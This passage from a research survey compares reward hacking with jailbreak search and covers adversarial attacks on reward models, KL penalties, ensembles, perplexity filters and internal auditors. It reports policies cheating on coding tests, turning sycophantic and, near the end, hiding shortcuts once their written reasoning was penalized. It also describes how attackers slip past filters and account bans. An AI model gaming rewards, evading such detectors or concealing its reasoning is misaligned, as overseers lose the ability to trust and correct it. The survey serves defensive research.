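The attacks exposed serious errors in large reward models. For a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork, human judges agreed in 100% of pairs that the attack's response was worse, even though the model had scored it higher. They agreed in 83% of pairs for an NVIDIA model with 70 billion parameters and 79% for one with 340 billion. The Skywork model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, the smaller NVIDIA model failed to penalize gibberish in the middle of long answers, and the larger one favored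 text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

Standard text attacks did much worse. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, succeeded in only 13% to 20% of the human-judged pairs. According to the paper, this is both because such attacks were designed for older, weaker classifiers and because they are meant to change a classifier's output while leaving the meaning of the text nearly intact. Fooling a reward model requires a response that is actually worse than the one it beats, and replacing a few words with synonyms seldom makes a good response bad, though it may raise the score.

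Word-level attacks can look harmless or highly effective depending on the starting text and the search budget. Tamber and colleagues found success rates above 90% for word-level edits, which seems to conflict with the result above. But their attacker began with a response that people had already rejected, so it only had to raise the score. It could also test up to 131,072 candidates for each response, while TextFooler produced no more than 100 variants.

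Ordinary policy training was also a poor attack. In a test with a gold reward, the researchers trained a policy against the target for three times the length that gave the best results. Only 1.3% of its responses scored above average with the target but near the bottom of the normal range of gold rewards, compared with 100% of Adv-RM's. Both policies wrote their own text and learned by reinforcement learning, but only Adv-RM's was rewarded for writing badly. Premise 2, that any search which maximizes a score will reach the score's errors, again looks too strong.

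The repaired reward models nevertheless made ordinary training more stable. Policies kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. Their best performance rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that performance declined later. This is evidence that a deliberate attack can find errors worth repairing before training. It is better evidence than the comparison by Tamber and colleagues because the ordinary runs here did eventually get worse.

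Some of that benefit may not require an attacker, since a much simpler method, which adds random responses to other prompts as losing examples, also made training more stable, though less so than Adv-RM. Adv-RM took three times as much computing time as conventional RLHF. Using more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The method also misses bad responses that both reward models overrate, because it relies on a difference between their scores.

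In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also train one policy to attack a reward model and a second model to recognize the attacks. They report broader transfer than Tamber and colleagues found. A policy that had learned to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without being rewarded for sycophancy, and a defender trained in one domain helped suppress hacks in others. However, transfer across domains is different from transfer across attack types. Hacks in coding and in conversation may look alike inside a reward model even when a swapped word and an inserted sentence do not.

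### Limits on the developer's own search

Developers can also leave the scoring model's errors in place and restrict how far a policy moves toward them, usually with a KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that the penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, but that the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence would therefore have worked just as well. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The paper cautions that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

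If a penalty mostly acts as early stopping, the hard part is knowing when to stop. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that provably avoids a fall in true reward. Like Skalse and colleagues, they describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so that every reward corresponds to a direction. Training first moves straight toward the proxy. When it reaches the edge of what any policy can do, it turns and follows the edge. Each later turn takes it further from the proxy's direction. If the true reward points within 30 degrees of the proxy, a step within 60 degrees of the proxy can't lower the true reward, so training can safely continue until its path turns more than 60 degrees from the proxy.

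The stopping rule requires a limit on how much the proxy reward and the true reward differ, which a developer can rarely know. Because the rule must allow for the worst true reward within that limit, it will often stop a run that could have kept improving. In 30,400 experiments on small simulated environments such as grids, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, and a cautious rule would also have stopped some of the other runs early.

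Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build the caution into the training objective. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of *r* with the proxy on the reference policy's behavior, and they train the policy to do well under the worst reward that fits this assumption. After rescaling both rewards to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on that behavior, any such reward has the form

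*r* × proxy + √(1 − *r*²) × *W*,

where *W* is uncorrelated with the proxy and otherwise unknown. In the worst case, *W* is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the old one. The policy's guaranteed average reward is then

*rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *P*²),

where *P* is its average proxy score. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures distance from the reference policy, like KL divergence, but counts large increases in probability more heavily.

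This guarantee is very conservative. The guaranteed reward exceeds the reference policy's reward only if χ² is less than *P*²/(1 − *r*²). For best-of-*n* selection with normally distributed proxy scores, a correlation of 0.4 guarantees an improvement only when *n* is 2 or 3, while a correlation of 0.9 guarantees one up to an *n* of about 50. The gold reward may keep rising well beyond these values of *n*, since the true reward function is unlikely to be the worst one possible.

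Liu, Sun and Zheng used a correlation *r* of 0.4 in their language-model experiment, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. An *ensemble*, which combines the scores of several reward models, improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy, and their method had a higher worst-case reward than the ensemble. However, there is no principled way to choose *r* when the true reward is unknown, and a correlation measured on the reference policy's behavior gives no information about responses that policy never produces.

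Ensembles rely on different reward models making different errors. Some average the models' scores, and others also subtract a penalty when the models disagree. In the Adv-RM experiments, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with gold reward among ordinary responses (−0.05). Among the attacks, which produced much larger disagreements, the correlation was −0.70. A disagreement penalty may therefore add mostly noise early in training and become useful only once the policy produces responses unlike the reward models' training data.

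*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes another change to the training procedure. Its authors warn that their theory covers only certain kinds of reward hacking, and they advise users to monitor for the rest.

A developer can also pause the search to repair the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a rough calculation of the benefit. Suppose a run covers a total distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, in *k* equal rounds with a new reward model for each. If the scaling law starts afresh every round with the same coefficients, the gold reward becomes

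*d*(α − β log(*d*/*k*)).

With *k* rounds, each using a new reward model, the highest possible gain is *k* times as large as with one reward model and comes at *k*² times the KL divergence. These assumptions are generous, since the formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds and later reward models may improve less. The formula still shows how valuable control over the timing of the rounds can be.

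### When someone else controls the search

A KL penalty works because the developer computes every policy update and can subtract the penalty first, and early stopping works because the developer can end the run. An outside attacker, however, chooses how long to search, which method to use and how to score the results, and has no reason to adopt a rule that makes success less likely. Max-min training has the same problem, since it makes the searching policy more cautious, which an attacker doesn't want.

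An ensemble carries over more easily because it changes the score. A provider can have several models check each reply before sending it. The attacker then needs a reply that gets past all of them, but can still exploit errors the checkers share, as a policy can when it is trained against an ensemble of reward models.

The closest equivalent of a KL penalty might be a filter that rejects improbable prompts. It would block many strings built from gradients. But a KL penalty discourages any departure from the reference model, while a filter lets the attacker search freely among the prompts it accepts. Natural-sounding attacks would usually pass, and in the experiments of Tamber and colleagues, hardening reduced such attacks least.

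Query limits are a partial substitute for early stopping. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's provider had recognized repeated variations of a request and allowed only 100 per account, the attack by Hughes and colleagues would have succeeded on about half as many requests as it did with 10,000 tries. However, an attacker with 100 accounts could still make all 10,000 tries.

Account bans penalize failed jailbreak attempts. Suppose 0.1% of attempts succeed and 1% lead to a ban. The attacker loses about ten accounts per success, or twenty if adversarial training halves the success rate. Adversarial training and stricter bans therefore reinforce each other. How much bans deter attackers depends on the cost of a new account and on how many honest users the provider bans by mistake. Bans also affect only searches on the provider's own service. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that attackers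 can develop prompts on open models and then use them on closed ones.

Developers have an advantage in training because they control the search, but that control helps only if they notice the problem. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one known pattern, the policy still exploited another flaw. A developer who saw only the rising reward would have had no reason to stop training.

### Repairing the policy and its reward model together

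If a jailbroken policy gives a harmful answer and the reward model that trained it scores that answer highly, further training against the same reward model will reinforce the jailbreak. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases and repairs both models.

The system uses a language model to write harmful requests that look legitimate, along with a harmful and a safe answer to each. The policy answers each request too, and an LLM judge rates that answer from 0, a complete refusal, to 5. The reward model scores the two prepared answers. Together, these results show whether the policy, the reward model, or both failed. When a type of request exposes a failure, the system generates more requests like it.

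The researchers repair the reward model first, training it on the cases it got wrong, mixed with general preference data and examples of harmless requests that a model shouldn't refuse. They then use it to retrain the policy on the prompts that had produced harmful answers, together with the same kinds of general data. If they retrained the policy first, they would be using a score that still contained the errors.

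The test used a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. The comparison model went through the same two stages using a general safety dataset of 10,800 preference pairs, while ARES used 4,000 examples found by its own search.

| Measure | Before safety repair | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to HarmBench requests | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe replies to StrongREJECT requests | 79% | 94% | 97% |
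| Harmless requests refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| Grade-school math | 80% | 77% | 82% |

The judge counted a reply as safe only if it refused completely, so a model could do well on the first two rows by refusing every request. The small rise in refusals of harmless requests suggests that the model had mostly learned to tell them from harmful ones. When the training mixture left out examples of harmless requests, the model refused 19% of such requests instead of 10%.

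Repairing the reward model seems to have helped. When the researchers retrained only the policy, using 3,000 prompts from the same search, 86% of the replies to HarmBench requests were safe. The full repair reached 91% with only 2,000 examples, so its advantage doesn't come from more data. On a difficult set of requests that models should refuse, the reward model's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8% after the repair, while its scores on ordinary chat and reasoning barely changed.

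Liang and colleagues searched again after the repair and found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. The second search used the same kinds of request as the first, so the drop shows how well the repair worked against attacks like those in its training data. Defenses tested only on fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them. ARES covers coherent requests in a single message, and Liang and colleagues note that they did not design it to stop optimized strings.

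Of the work covered here, ARES tries most directly to fix both problems with one repair, but its published tests measure only jailbreaks. If the repaired reward model recognizes harmful answers more often, it should be harder for a policy to earn reward with them, though the model may still overrate flattery or empty openers. To measure how much the repair delays reward hacking, researchers could train policies against the original and repaired reward models until one of the policies starts to decline, as in the Adv-RM experiments.

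## Which detection methods carry over

Account bans, early stopping and repairs all depend on someone noticing the problem. Checking one prompt or response at a time works for both jailbreak search and reward hacking, because a provider can read what users send and a developer can read what a policy writes. A detector can also look for a trend across many texts, such as a proxy score that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stalls. Trends are easy to follow in a training run because the developer sees every step, but they are harder to follow in a jailbreak search because the provider sees only what each account sends, which may be a small part of the search.

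### Improbable text

Optimized text often looks strange, and *perplexity* measures how unlikely the text is under a language model. The model assigns each token a probability, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative log of those probabilities. If every token has a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. A perplexity filter flags texts above a threshold, which designers usually choose using clean examples. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 1% of 100 clean texts for each task.

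Jailbreak strings built from a model's gradients are easy to spot by their perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small early language model, and found that it was exceedingly high for prompts ending in such strings. A filter based on perplexity alone also flagged many ordinary prompts. A classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length fixed this and still caught most of the attacks.

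Phrases aimed at judges are harder to catch. Raina and colleagues tested perplexity as a detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. Their figures imply that the best threshold caught 85% of chat replies attacked with one four-word phrase but also flagged about 23% of the clean replies. For summaries attacked with a two-word phrase, the best threshold caught 99% only by also flagging about 85% of the clean summaries.

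A short phrase has little effect on the average over a long text. If a 200-token reply has a perplexity of 10 and an attacker adds six tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity of the whole reply rises only to about 12. A *windowed* filter checks short stretches of text, and a ten-token window containing all six added tokens has a perplexity of about 630.

An attacker can respond by searching for more natural text. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for text that makes a judge choose the attacker's response over any other. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the search also favored text with low perplexity. Shi and colleagues tested the attack against a plain perplexity filter, a windowed perplexity filter and *known-answer detection*, which gives a model the suspect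 text and an instruction to output a particular phrase. If the phrase is missing from the output, something in the text has probably overridden the instruction. The survey reports that these detectors missed 40% to 100% of the attacks, although one of its tables gives a minimum of 70%. Shi and colleagues call all three insufficient.

Known-answer detection can fail when injected text misleads a model about its main task without overriding the test instruction. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025), it missed every malicious tool description. It would probably also miss an empty opener such as "Thought process:", which contains no instruction.

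### Fluent text from training

Policy training is a hard case for these filters because it tends to produce fluent text. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues trained a language model to write instructions for a second model, which answered questions and did not change during training (*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The first model's reward was the score, from 1 to 10, that a judge gave the answers. The researchers compared the results with several simpler ways of fooling a judge. They set a ten-token windowed filter to flag no more than 5% of untouched answers, and asked 16 people who knew about the attacks to pick out manipulated answers.

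| How the answer was manipulated | Flagged by the filter | Flagged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | up to 5% | 12% |
| Made longer | 9% | 49% |
| Claim that most people would give it top marks | 7% | 100% |
| Invented book citation | 12% | 96% |
| Original answer followed by a "polished" one | 34% | 95% |
| Phrase found by word-by-word search | 96% | 97% |
| Instructions learned in training | 10% | 14% |

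The filter missed some attacks that were obvious to people, such as a claim that most people love the answer, because they were written in normal English. Neither the filter nor people caught the answers shaped by training. The judge gave these answers an average score of 7.93, compared with 7.29 for untouched ones, but people rated them almost the same, at 6.24 and 6.22. The trained instructions did not improve accuracy on math and reasoning questions, but they led to clearer headings and paragraphs, which may be what the judge rewarded. People had little to detect because a typical answer was no worse than before.

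Because an unchanged model wrote these answers, they were likely to stay fluent. In ordinary policy training, a KL penalty has a similar effect. For responses from a trained policy, the average negative log probability under the reference model is

entropy of the policy + KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where entropy measures how varied the responses are. If a policy has moved 10 nats and its responses are 200 tokens long, the KL term adds only 0.05 per token, which raises perplexity by about 5%. Training often makes responses less varied, so perplexity may even fall.

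Perplexity filters help against garbled strings in both jailbreak search and reward hacking, but do little against fluent text in either. The empty openers that policies learned in earlier experiments are made of likely words. It is unlikely for a response to stop after the opener, but a filter that scores only the visible words doesn't detect this. Attackers can also stick to likely text, as *AdvJudge-Zero* does.

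### Signals inside the reward model

A response that looks ordinary may still leave traces inside the model that scores it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (ARA), Beigi and colleagues trained a *hacker* policy to exploit a fixed reward model and an *auditor* to recognize the exploits. The auditor is a small network that reads the numbers the reward model computes just before its final score. It outputs the probability that a response is genuine. The hacker's reward is

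proxy score + 0.5 × log(auditor's probability) − 0.1 × KL,

so it does best with responses that score highly and also get past the auditor.

Some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may be good rather than exploits, so the researchers compared each one with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. They calculated its excess reward by dividing its lead over the preferred response by the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. If the reward model gives the rejected response 1, the preferred one 2 and the hacker's 4, the excess is 2. The researchers then multiplied the excess by 1 − *C* and treated responses with high results as likely exploits. *C* is close to 1 if, inside the reward model, the hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. In this example, the result is 0.2 if *C* is 0.9 and 1.8 if *C* is 0.1.

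The auditor had learned to do more than measure *C*. The researchers checked this with a test in which genuine responses had low values of *C* and exploits had high ones. They measured *AUC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, which is 0.5 for guessing. The auditor's average AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

In another test, the researchers chose 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits that all had high proxy scores. The reward model's scores barely separated them, averaging 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, and the auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's internal numbers evidently contained information about exploits that its final score left out.

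The researchers then used the auditor during ordinary policy training, multiplying each reward by the square or cube of the auditor's probability. With the square, a response rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Measure | Before training | No defense | KL penalty | Adv-RM | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
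|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Three other defenses, including an ensemble of reward models, also did worse than the auditor on every measure of exploitation and quality in the table. The retrained reward model is the most useful comparison because it learned from the same hacker's responses. Checking every response during training worked better than retraining the reward model once on the hacker's responses. GPT-4 labeled which coding answers were cheating, so the results may leave out cheating it missed.

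The auditor's accuracy figures are inconsistent. For sycophancy, the paper reports that it misclassified 6.8% of one group and 8.6% of the other. With these error rates, the auditor would put both responses in a random pair, one from each group, on the right side of its threshold at least 85% of the time. It ranks every such pair correctly, so the AUC should be at least 0.85, but the paper reports 0.82. The error rates must come from an easier set of responses, so the AUC is the safer guide.

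Detection transferred between some kinds of hack but not others. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, close to their performance on the task they were trained on. When either task was coding, the AUC fell to 0.55 to 0.62, not much better than guessing.

The sycophancy auditor may have contributed little to reducing cheating on coding tests. Using it in training reduced cheating from 61.3% to 48.2%, but in the main experiments a KL penalty alone reduced Llama-2-7B's cheating from 60.8% to 47.9%, and ARA also includes a KL penalty. Transfer from sycophancy to length is more convincing. The sycophancy auditor cut the average response from 347 tokens to 178, while the KL penalty alone left Llama-2-7B's average at 271.

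ARA needs access to the reward model's internals, but *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) needs only responses from the policy before and after training. It trains a new network to pick out the one response in a group that came from the trained policy rather than the starting policy. The network's score estimates the implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt. *IR³* breaks this score into separate features and flags those that contribute unusually strongly on a small set of known hacks.

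The resulting detector had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for thresholds on the proxy score. It starts from known hacks, so it is better suited to finding more examples of them than to discovering new kinds. ReGap, which picked out prompts containing a backdoor, also uses the implicit reward, so that reward is a natural candidate for a detector that works in both settings.

### A test across the two settings

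The published tests of ARA and IR³ cover reward hacking but not jailbreaks. To test whether an auditor's skill carries over to jailbreaks, researchers could score both kinds of failure with one reward model. They would collect harmful replies to jailbreak prompts and hacked responses from a policy trained against that reward model, then keep only the failures that score highly, since a low score already reveals a problem.

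The researchers would then train one auditor on the jailbroken replies and another on the hacks, and test each on both. Both sets would need good responses on the same subjects, including safe answers to harmful requests. Otherwise an auditor trained on jailbreaks might learn only to recognize dangerous topics. A third auditor, trained on both kinds of failure, would show how well a single detector could catch both.

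If the first two auditors did nearly as well as the third, the two kinds of failure would look alike inside the reward model, and one detector could detect both. An AUC near 0.5 on the kind an auditor wasn't trained on would mean each setting needs its own training data. ARA's results give some reason to expect weak transfer, since its auditors trained on sycophancy barely detected coding hacks, even though both are forms of reward hacking. The experiment should also include fluent jailbreaks, because a detector that transfers only to garbled strings adds little to a perplexity filter.

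### Trends across many texts

A detector that is nearly useless on a single response can still reveal a trend across many. The windowed filter used by Alazraki and colleagues flagged up to 5% of untouched answers and 10% of those shaped by training, so a single flag is weak evidence. But if those rates held for 1,000 answers from each of two stages of a training run, the filter would flag about 50 at the first stage and 100 at the second, a difference of more than four standard errors. The developer would know that something had changed, although it might be a harmless change in style.

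Comparing the proxy score with an independent measure helps to detect reward hacking, but the gap can take a long time to appear. In the ARA experiments without an auditor, coding performance fell below its starting level soon after the policy learned to exploit the tests. When the reward model favored length, true performance peaked early and then declined. With sycophancy, the proxy score and true performance rose together for much of the run before separating, so an early check would have found nothing wrong. Measuring exposure before training can suggest which known flaws to watch for, but a developer has to keep checking throughout the run.

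The independent measure also has to avoid the judge's errors. Alazraki and colleagues had the answers scored by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, none of which had taken part in training. All three judges scored the trained answers higher than the untouched ones, and GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 6.40 to 6.71. Human raters saw no such improvement, so a developer who relied on any of these judges would have seen a gain that the human ratings didn't support.

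Providers can look for trends within an account. Suppose a model refuses 1% of an ordinary user's requests and 99% of an attacker's. If refusals were independent, an ordinary user would have a chance of about 1 in 700,000 of getting five or more refusals in 20 requests, so a provider could identify the attacker quickly. But real refusals cluster, and a toxicologist may get many in a day without doing anything wrong.

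An attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts also hides the trend, unless the provider can recognize reworded requests as related. If the attacker developed the prompt on an open model, the provider has only a single prompt and reply to examine.

### When the detector becomes part of the score

A developer with a good detector may want to penalize whatever it flags, as ARA does by reducing the reward. The detector's errors then become part of the score, and a policy can learn to exploit them too. Beigi and colleagues keep ARA's auditor fixed at this stage, arguing that it can withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a hacker trained to evade it.

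Another experiment in the paper suggests caution. When the hacker was trained to maximize the reduced reward itself, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, which still left many. That hacker was competing with an auditor that was still learning, so a finished auditor might do better. But a policy that trains for longer than those in the paper has more time to find the auditor's mistakes.

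Developers can also look for hacking in a model's written reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.
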